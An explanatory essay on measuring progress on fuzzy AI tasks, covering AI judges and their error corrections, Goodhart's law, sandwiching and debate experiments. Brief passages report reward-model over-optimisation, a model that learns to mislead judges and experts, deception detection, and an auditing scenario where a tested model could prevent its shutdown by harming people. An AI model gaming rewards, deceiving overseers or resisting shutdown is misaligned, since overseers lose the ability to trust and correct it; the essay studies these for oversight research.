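# Measuring progress on fuzzy tasks that lack a clean aligned metric

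## What makes a task fuzzy, and what an aligned metric would be

AI researchers usually track progress with a score, such as the share of test problems a system solves or the number of games it wins. They call a task *fuzzy* when no such score exists. For example, nobody has an answer key for good health advice or a formula for the worth of a research proposal. Fuzzy tasks cause particular trouble in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. Someone who tries a new training method on a fuzzy task still has to find out whether the method helped.

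In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra explained the difficulty by comparing two tasks, the first of which is the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero plays better moves than the best human players, and probably makes moves that those players could not reliably recognise as good. Nobody has to recognise them, because a short piece of code can apply the rules to determine who won. With enough training, this win-or-loss signal is sufficient to bring out the program's full playing strength.

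The other task is health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra suspected it could advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But GPT-3 had learned to continue whatever text it received, and its answers tended to resemble those of a random internet user. No rule like the rules of Go could score the advice, so it was unclear how to train the model to give the best advice it could, or how to tell when it was doing so.

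Cotra calls a task fuzzy when no simple training signal, generated by an algorithm or written into code, is adequate for it. A task can be very hard without being fuzzy at all, as Go is. As a rough test, Cotra suggests that a task is probably not fuzzy enough to count if a model can reach superhuman performance on it without any human feedback or demonstrations. Cotra considers driving mostly not fuzzy, because simple signals such as the distance to other cars, the position in the lane and the smoothness of acceleration are probably adequate for training.

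### From crisp to fuzzy

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, placed tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy in his 2024 essay *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts this spectrum and describes its two ends. A crisp task has clear criteria for success that people can verify, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. The paper's examples of fuzzy tasks are identifying objects in images and working out what a research paper implies.

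In the first of those examples, people rarely disagree about whether a picture contains a bus, but they cannot write down the rule they use to tell. So although experts often disagree on fuzzy tasks, a task can be fuzzy without such disagreement. What makes it fuzzy, by Cotra's definition, is that no simple algorithm can adequately determine whether an output is good.

Most real work falls between the two ends. *Benchmarking real work* (2026), a post about testing AI systems on software engineering, calls a task fuzzy to the extent that it is hard to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues add that tasks which look crisp from outside contain many small judgement calls. For example, an AI agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Test designers also leave out tasks they cannot easily grade, and *Benchmarking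 real work* argues that HCAST, a benchmark of software tasks, may for this reason overstate what models can do on long real projects.

The important fuzzy tasks for alignment are those that Bowkis and colleagues call *hard to supervise*, where human judgement is systematically flawed. The bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people cannot state the rule but still get the answer right. Averaging over more graders removes much of the error when their mistakes are unrelated, but when they all make the same mistake, it only increases confidence in the wrong answer. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. The belief was widespread despite a lack of evidence, so polling more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected it. That took the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special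 relativity in 1905.

### How ground truth can be missing

*Benchmarking real work* gives two reasons why a task may be hard to evaluate. Sometimes the goal itself is unclear. A manager who asks for a good document on company culture may be unable to say what would make one draft better than another. In other cases the goal is clear, but it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test for benefits to the general population. A better study would settle the question about the diet, but somebody would have to decide what the culture document was for before any study could show which draft was best.

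Checking an output means comparing it with the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer or the output's true quality. Even when the goal is clear, the ground truth can be unavailable because it is expensive to obtain, it comes late, experts dispute it, or nobody can safely observe it.

The most ordinary obstacle is the effort that grading takes. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. *Benchmarking real work* suggests a budget for human grading: over a task's lifetime, grading should take about as much effort as having a person do the task once. If each grade takes 5% of that effort, the budget covers about twenty grades, which is enough to compare a few models but far too few to train one. Still, money and labour can overcome this obstacle. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* (2026) objects to lumping all such tasks together, and a commenter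 on the post expects AI to take over the merely expensive ones much sooner than the rest.

Delay is harder to fix with money. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes a common argument among AI researchers that even peer review often cannot show how much a research idea will matter, and that only time and real-world use can. If that takes five years, the result is of little use to a training method that needs feedback now.

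Experts may also disagree even when they have all the relevant material. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. When the researchers worked alone, the preferences implied by two people's scores matched only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Some of the disagreement was noise from researchers misreading a proposal, but some was real disagreement about whether a technique would work, for which it is unclear what the ground truth should be.

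The obstacle most specific to alignment is that testing for it directly can be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but patients may die if it fails, while a petri dish experiment is safe but its result may not carry over to patients. The direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to deploy it and observe what it does, but a failure could be catastrophic. According to the note, researchers who only want to make models more capable have an easier task, because a good idea eventually improves benchmark results, which they can observe at tolerable risk.

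Wei's essay lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. A task lacks one of these properties when the truth is disputed, arrives late, or is expensive to obtain. The list doesn't cover danger, which is rarely a concern for the puzzles and programs Wei discusses.

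The table places five tasks on these distinctions.

| Task | Position on the spectrum | Is the goal clear? | What keeps graders from the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Crisp | Yes | Little; a competent reader or a proof-checking program can go through the steps |
| Spotting a bus in a picture | Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Yes | Nothing; a glance settles it |
| Summarising a text | Fuzzy, moderately easy to supervise | Partly; it depends on what the reader needs | Cost, since the grader must also read the original |
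| Judging a research proposal | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise | Partly | Cost, delay and expert dispute |
| Deciding whether a model is deceptive | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | In outline | Expert dispute, and in serious cases danger |

A hurried reader can still misjudge a crisp task, since current models sometimes produce compelling but false proofs, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. But the flaw in a false proof can be found, and pointing to the bad step settles the argument, whereas nothing comparable settles an argument about a research proposal.

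The verdict on deception is the most awkward of the five. To test a deception detector, researchers need cases they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field currently lacks such examples and that collecting them faces several concrete obstacles. A false statement does not establish deception, because the model may be mistaken. As Baig and colleagues put it, the verdict depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is itself difficult. The strongest evidence would be a capable model acting on a deception in the real world, but researchers should not wait for that to happen.

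### Aligned metrics and their stand-ins

An *aligned metric* is a measure that rises when, and only when, the output gets closer to what people want from the task. Win rate is very nearly an aligned metric for playing Go. Nobody has a perfect one for a fuzzy task such as giving health advice. It would have to rise as the advice became more accurate and more useful to the patient, and stay the same if the model only learned to sound more confident.

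Researchers therefore use *proxies*, measurable stand-ins that capture part of what an aligned metric would capture. *TastyBench*, a project to measure how well language models can tell promising research from unpromising, uses the speed at which a paper gathers citations:

V(t) = dC/dt

Here C is the number of citations the paper has received by time t. The project counts citations in fixed time windows, fits a straight line and ranks papers by the line's slope. This requires no experts and plausibly reflects how much a paper helped other researchers. But it would also reward a mediocre paper on a fashionable subject.

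Human approval is the most common proxy on fuzzy tasks. In *training from human feedback*, people rate a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they favoured. People cannot rate everything a model produces during training, so developers usually collect a limited set of ratings and use them to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how a person would rate a new output. An *AI judge* is a language model that grades another model's output, often by following written instructions. Each of these stand-ins can add error. For example, people's ratings may not match the quality of the output, and a reward model may mispredict those ratings.

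Anthropic's checks on its own models show how much the field depends on such measures. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes automated auditing, in which one model places the model under test in a scenario and tries to make it misbehave. The scenario might be an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. An AI judge then grades the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best alignment metric available so far. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) likewise describes evaluations such as the company's auditing tool Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

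### Training signals and evaluation metrics

A *training signal* is the feedback that a training procedure uses to change a model. An *evaluation metric* is the measure researchers use afterwards to check whether the change improved the model. In Go, the game result serves as both, so the distinction is easy to miss.

A training signal has to be fast and take few resources to produce, because training may use it many thousands of times. An evaluation metric can take more time and resources, since a modest sample is often enough to compare two methods. For example, a hospital might spare three doctors for a week to grade two hundred answers to patients' questions. Their grades would make a respectable evaluation, but the doctors could not supply the feedback for an entire training run. A task can therefore have a usable metric even if it lacks any adequate training signal.

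It also helps to keep the two apart when one measure could do both jobs, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises the signal, including the signal's mistakes. Cotra describes a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts using a reward model built from human judgements. When they optimised too hard against the reward model, the summaries became strange, repetitive and sometimes offensive. The reward model's own scores could not have exposed the problem, since the model had been trained to raise them, so someone had to check the summaries another way. A *held-out measure* is one that researchers never use in training or selection and keep only for checking results. The definition rules out selection because picking the best of fifty trained models by a measure also favours models that happen to exploit its errors.

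Some alignment experiments deliberately withhold from training a signal that the researchers could easily have used. Cotra proposed experiments, now known as *sandwiching*, in which less capable people supervise a model and more capable people judge the result. In one version, people who barely know French oversee a model that translates between English and French, and the goal is to match the quality that bilingual supervisors would have achieved. Training on feedback from bilingual people would probably produce a better translator, but it would defeat the purpose of the experiment, which is to imitate a future in which models know more than any available supervisor. The supervisors therefore have to work without expert help. The researchers still need experts to judge the result, because otherwise they could not tell a method that works from one that has only convinced the people using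 it.

A fuzzy task can still have an aligned metric, because Cotra's definition excludes only simple signals that an algorithm can generate. The metric can draw on a specialist's opinion, a slow and careful reading of the whole text, or an answer that the researchers know and the model's supervisors do not. Such sources are often partial, and on the hardest tasks they may be wrong. Researchers still need as aligned a metric as they can get, because without one, nobody will be able to tell when one method for improving health advice is much better than another.

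## How a flawed measure can still register progress

A measure can be inaccurate and still show which of two methods gives better health advice. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy still correctly shows that a dieter has lost five kilograms, because it adds the same error to both readings. Similarly, researchers comparing two training methods need to know whether the share of good answers went up, which is easier to find out than the share itself. A grader who makes many mistakes can still show this, as long as the mistakes affect both systems equally.

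### What a pass/fail judge reports

Suppose an AI judge reads a large number of a system's answers and passes or fails each one. Let q be the system's true success rate, meaning the share of its answers that are good. Two numbers describe how reliable the judge is. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of bad answers that it fails. The answers that pass are then a mixture of good ones and of bad ones that slipped through:

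observed rate = q·Se + (1 − q)(1 − Sp)

Now take two systems with true success rates q₁ and q₂. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed difference = (q₂ − q₁)(Se + Sp − 1)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, such as a coin flip. At any value in between, the measured difference between two systems is smaller than the true difference, but the better system still scores higher.

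For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.5. Suppose a new training method raises the true success rate from 40% to 60%. The judge passes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% of the old system's answers and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of the new system's. The true gain of 20 points appears as a gain of 10.

The new system's score of 60% happens to be exactly right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. A weak system produces many bad answers, so the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails, and the score comes out too high. For a strong system, the reverse happens and the score comes out too low. For the judge in this example, the two kinds of error balance at a true success rate of 60%.

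The shrinkage makes progress harder to detect. With 100 answers from each system, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 20 points is easy to tell from chance but a gain of 10 may not be. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many answers, so this judge would have to grade about 400 answers per system to show the gain as clearly as a perfect grader could with 100. AI judges are cheap and fast to run, so researchers can often do this.

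*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same kind of shrinkage for noisy human labels. It also works out how best to use a limited number of labels to tell which of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories) is more accurate. Benchmark designers often collect several labels for each item and take the majority. With three labels per item, this makes the observed gap in accuracy at most 1.5 times as large as with one. Spreading the same labels over three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so it is the better choice. This advice fails if the labelling errors favour the worse classifier or if new items are expensive. Research proposals could easily be expensive, since somebody has to write each one.

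### When the errors are unequal

Suppose instead that training makes the model's answers more confident and better organised, but no more accurate. The true success rate stays at 40%. Bad answers become harder for the judge to spot, so its specificity on this system falls to 0.5. The judge then passes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62% of the answers.

The score has risen by 12 points although the advice is no better. It is also 2 points higher than the score of the system that really improved to 60%, so anyone choosing between the two by score would pick the wrong one. Grading more answers would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's 62% pass rate.

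Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which unequal errors reversed the ranking of two models. Two AI judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. According to the key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind Qwen. They were much worse at grading Gemma, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18 on its answers compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the judges' J values for the two models were much closer, and the models were within half a point of each other, but both judges still put Gemma about 4 points behind. Small differences in raw scores are therefore weak evidence even when a judge seems to grade both systems about equally well.

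A judge is especially likely to make unequal errors when the systems it grades are better than it is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a judge can even reverse a ranking completely. For example, a judge might answer 100 yes-or-no questions itself, get 80 right, and pass any answer that matches its own. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. B is the better system, but it scores 85% and A scores 95%, because a system loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. The effect was milder when the model Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions correctly itself, judged ten leading models on the exam benchmark MMLU, but the resulting ranking still differed greatly from the true one.

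A high rate of agreement with the ground truth does not rule this out. If a judge is right about 90% of each system's answers, its errors could raise one system's score by 10 points and lower another's by 10. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the correct order without further assumptions.

### Correcting the judge with a small trusted sample

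Researchers can find out how a judge errs by having qualified people grade a small sample of the outputs as well. One way to use these trusted labels comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The Rogan-Gladen correction solves the formula for the observed rate to recover q:

q = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

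The trusted sample provides estimates of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). For the persuasive system, the correction gives (0.62 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.3 = 40%, which is the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the correction requires Se + Sp to differ from 1, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. A J close to zero is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies small errors in the estimates.

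Lee and colleagues applied the correction to AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They treated the votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. The judge's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models tested. After the researchers estimated the judge's errors from a tenth of the pairs and corrected for them, the average bias fell close to zero. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

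*Prediction-powered inference* uses the trusted sample differently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Applied to a judge, it takes the average score on a large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on the trusted one:

estimate = judge's average on the large sample − (judge's average − experts' average, on the trusted sample)

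Suppose the judge passes 62% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade another 200 and pass 39%, while the judge passes 60% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 21 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 62 − 21 = 41%. This is slightly higher than the experts' 39% because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 answers were a little worse than the 10,000.

The method works with any judge, however biased, but a poor one can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ. When the weight is zero, the estimate is the experts' average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the experts' grades alone.

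### What each correction assumes

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the trusted sample as on the outputs under test. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same on both, which researchers can ensure by having experts grade a random sample of the outputs under test.

The assumptions matter most when researchers reuse old labels to save money. The table shows both corrections applied to the three systems from the example, ignoring sampling noise. The reused labels come from the original system, on which the judge had a specificity of 0.7 and scored 10 points too high.

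| System | True rate | Judge's raw score | Rogan-Gladen, reused labels | Prediction-powered, reused labels | Either method, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Really improved | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Only more persuasive | 40% | 62% | 64% | 52% | 40% |

Rogan-Gladen estimates the real improvement correctly because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as before and only the mix of good and bad answers has changed. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason when the true success rate may differ between the trusted sample and the test. In the same case, prediction-powered inference with reused labels wrongly subtracts 10 points. Both methods fail on the persuasive system, and Rogan-Gladen does worse than no correction because it turns a false gain of 12 points into one of 24.

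Fiedler observed this on the biology questions. When both models shared one set of labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, much further from the truth than the raw scores. With separate labels for each model, the corrected estimates were too uncertain to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points, nearly three times the true figure. Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each system they compare, and make weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems.

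New labels for every system take time and money, and the judge may not reduce the number needed by much. In the example, the judge's verdicts on the original system correlate only weakly with the truth, so even unlimited verdicts would make 200 expert grades only about as informative as 260. For pass/fail verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the judge agrees with the ground truth no more often than the system under test succeeds. This limit does not apply when judging a task is much easier than doing it, but on many fuzzy tasks judging is the hard part.

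It can be better to grade the system directly with human labels than to use a judge and correct its scores. Lee and colleagues compared direct grading with the Rogan-Gladen correction, using a fixed number of human labels. Their formula implies that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can do better than direct grading. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

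Most of these methods also assume that researchers choose which items to label without looking at earlier results. Sites that rank models often use earlier results to collect more votes on the pairs that are still close. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the prediction-powered approach to this case.

### When there are no trusted labels

Without trusted labels, researchers have one observed number and three unknowns: the true success rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. An observed rate of 62% fits a true rate of 40% with a specificity of 0.5 and a true rate of 64% with a specificity of 0.7 equally well. More judging cannot rule out either possibility.

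Researchers can still compare systems if they have good reason to think that the judge errs equally on them. They can also work out how unequal the errors would have to be to explain a result. In the example, specificity would have to fall by 0.2 to produce a 12-point gain without any improvement. If it fell by at most 0.1, no more than 6 of the 12 points could be false. But researchers would need to justify that limit with knowledge about the judge and the systems, because the scores alone contain no evidence for it.

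Experts may share a misconception on tasks that are hard to supervise. Lee and colleagues define true accuracy by human judgement, as most of this work does, so even a perfect correction will reproduce the humans' mistakes.

### Why selection weakens a proxy

The judge's scores mean something different once developers use them to choose outputs as well as grade them. Suppose developers return to the original system, with its true success rate of 40%, and show users only the answers that the judge passes. Out of every 100 answers, the judge passes 32 good ones and 18 bad ones, so 64% of the selected answers are good, a real gain of 24 percentage points. But if the judge grades the selected answers again and gives the same verdicts, its score rises 50 points, from 50% to 100%. The measured gain is now about twice the real one, whereas it was half the real one when the judge only graded outputs.

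The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot fix this score using the old labels. It would estimate the true success rate at 140%, because it assumes that the judge still catches 70% of bad answers. The judge catches none of the bad answers among those selected, because it has already missed all of them.

This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. This can happen even when the measure and the goal were strongly correlated beforehand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true goal over the behaviour of some ordinary system. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Behaviour that the system almost never shows has almost no effect on the correlation, so the proxy can be badly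 wrong about it without anyone noticing.

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an odd phrase that earns the judge's highest score but makes the answer worthless. A check of 200 random answers would probably not include one. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten answers, there is about a 1% chance that the ten include one. With a thousand answers, the chance is 63%. Training can search through far more outputs than that, and experiments on over-optimisation have shown true quality falling while the proxy score keeps rising.

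Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selection can break the link between a proxy and a goal. They call the simplest *regressional*. The proxy equals the goal plus some random error:

M = G + noise

An output with a very high proxy score probably has high true quality, but its score was probably also raised by error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an output that scores 10 points above average will have an expected quality only 5 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player.

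Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect measure, but in this simple model it is fairly harmless, because higher scores still mean higher quality on average. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when extremely large errors are common enough, optimizing the measure further can be useless or even harm the goal. The highest scores then come more from huge errors than from high quality.

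In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches outputs so unusual that the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an instrument that measures wind speed accurately up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. Someone who studied its readings in ordinary weather would misjudge the damage a hurricane could do. Similarly, health advice may improve as it mentions more possible causes of a symptom, but an answer that lists two hundred is useless to a patient.

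*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher can raise a student's grade without teaching the student anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version that could affect language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for those scores then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

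The remaining type, *adversarial* Goodhart, involves another agent that responds to the measure. According to a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. An agent may also start with its own aims and exploit a measure it knows others will rely on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak for such strategies and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger models.

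Experts can detect the other three types of Goodhart failure by grading new samples of the selected outputs, if they can recognise a good answer. Adversarial Goodhart is harder to detect this way, because a model that has learned to mislead an AI judge may mislead the experts too.

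## Sandwiching experiments, where experts test but do not train

In a sandwiching experiment on health advice, people without medical knowledge might supervise the model while doctors only grade its advice. If the doctors approve, the supervisors have found a way to get good advice from a model that knows more about medicine than they do.

### How the design works

The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of the experts. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggests two tasks besides translation. In one, the model writes short functions that solve programming puzzles, and its supervisors cannot program. In the other, it writes long answers to questions in economics or physics for people who know very little about the subject.

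In each case, experts first train one version of the model with their own demonstrations and feedback, which shows how good it can get. The researchers then start again without the experts and look for a procedure that lets the less capable group train a model to the same standard.

The supervisors would probably fail if they only rated the model's outputs, so the researchers give them some kind of aid, and the experiment tests that aid. Cotra suggests training other models to explain technical terms or to find and summarise relevant papers. Researchers could also split a problem among many people, or get the model to explain its reasons in terms the supervisors understand. Better instructions might also help, as might ways of separating the supervisors' good judgements from their careless ones.

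*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the supervisors keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the aid and run the inner loop again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because once a model is better than every expert, nobody will be able to check the supervisors' judgment.

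### Choosing a task

A follow-up to Cotra's proposal, also from 2021, set out four criteria for a good sandwiching project. The project needs an aligned metric, which can come from experts or another source of ground truth. It also needs a *narrowly superhuman* model, one that could do the particular task better than its supervisors. Researchers can create that gap by choosing supervisors who lack the relevant knowledge, or by limiting the supervisors' time or the amount of text they see.

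The third criterion is *headroom*, the gap between what baseline methods score on the aligned metric and what the model could score. The baseline should fall short because it trains the model towards the wrong goal, not because the model lacks ability. In the weak version of this criterion, larger models score higher, but a model of any size could do much better with a better training signal. Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries met this version. In the strong version, larger models do no better, or stay far below the best possible score however large they get. Researchers would prefer a task that meets the strong version, since nobody could fix the problem just by building a bigger model.

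Finally, the project needs a simple, natural approach that the researchers expect to work. They should try complicated schemes only after simple ones have failed.

The follow-up then scored a sample project in which a model answers questions about a document that nearly fills its context window (the amount of text it can read at once). Each supervisor sees only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The metric gets 5 out of 5, because anyone who reads the whole document can tell whether an answer is right.

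The model scores only 3, partly because it outperforms its supervisors only when they cannot see the text. Good questions are also hard to find. If a single snippet contains the answer, supervision is too easy, and if the answer depends on several distant passages, a 2021 model might not find it either. Headroom scores 2 because a model with no special training might already do almost as well as a carefully supervised one, and a larger model would do better still.

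The plan of attack scores 4. One model learns to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, another learns to find the most convincing snippet, and a third learns to pick answers likely to have such support. The plan could fail when a question takes several steps of reasoning or when a snippet is misleading out of context.

Hiding the text from supervisors gives researchers a clean metric, because they can reveal the truth at any time, but it also makes the handicap artificial. The supervisors lack a text, whereas a person without medical training lacks a skill, and could read everything the doctor has read and still misjudge the advice. Most later experiments accepted this handicap in return for a reliable score.

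### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were the first to try the design. They used multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU, which covers school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers allowed participants only five. Both tasks are crisp, but the researchers used them as stand-ins for fuzzy ones.

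The researchers also simplified the design by using published answers in place of experts and by letting participants chat with the model but not train it. Five people worked on each benchmark, but the researchers left one person in each group out of the results because that person did better on their own than the model did. These two people scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. The remaining four in each group answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

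| Benchmark | One person alone | Model alone, at its best | One person with the model | Four people with the model, voting | Estimate for experts or unhurried readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% | 78% | 90% |
| QuALITY, five-minute limit | 49% | 67% | 77% | 86% | 94% |

A person and the model together scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and beat the person alone by even more. Experiments that use weaker models in place of people often report a similar comparison as a single score, called the performance gap recovered. The supervisors were worse at judging when they had succeeded. When their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. This matters because the inner loop ends when the supervisors are convinced.

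The participants did well partly because they could check the model's claims. Some asked it about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether it contradicted itself. Others asked for a quotation and looked it up in the story. Participants found the model less helpful when a question was open to interpretation. For example, when they asked for a story's message, it tended to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text. Such questions were the closest the experiment came to a fuzzy task, so its good results may not carry over to fuzzy tasks.

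### Debate with human judges

A person who chats with a model has to find its mistakes alone. In *debate*, a method from 2018, two models argue for different answers and try to expose flaws in each other's arguments. A less knowledgeable judge then picks an answer. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by hiding the QuALITY stories from the judges altogether. The debaters could read the story and show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers wanted the best debaters they could get, so they used people as debaters as well as judges. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

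For comparison, the researchers also ran *consultancies*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. The judge does not know which. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When consultants argued for the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

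Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 played the experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges often caught it without an opponent's help.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better arguments from GPT-4 Turbo by generating 16 at a time and having a model choose the most persuasive. The 21 human judges, who again could not see the QuALITY stories, reached 88% accuracy after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% without any arguments.

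The researchers also varied how persuasive the experts were, this time with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The judge's approval is a proxy and the correct answer is the ground truth, so selecting for approval improved true quality in debate and reduced it in consultancy. This is good evidence for debate, but it comes from a task with clear right answers and a text to quote. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater who did not have to supply genuine quotations could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. Debaters arguing over whether a research idea will work may have nothing decisive to quote.

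Instead of hiding a text from the judges, two newer studies used judges who really lacked knowledge or held false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for a set of experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. These tasks were still crisp, because the researchers knew which statements were true.

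| Task | Experts | Judges' accuracy beforehand | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, 2023 | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden stories, 2023 | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | AI models | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Science and technology, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

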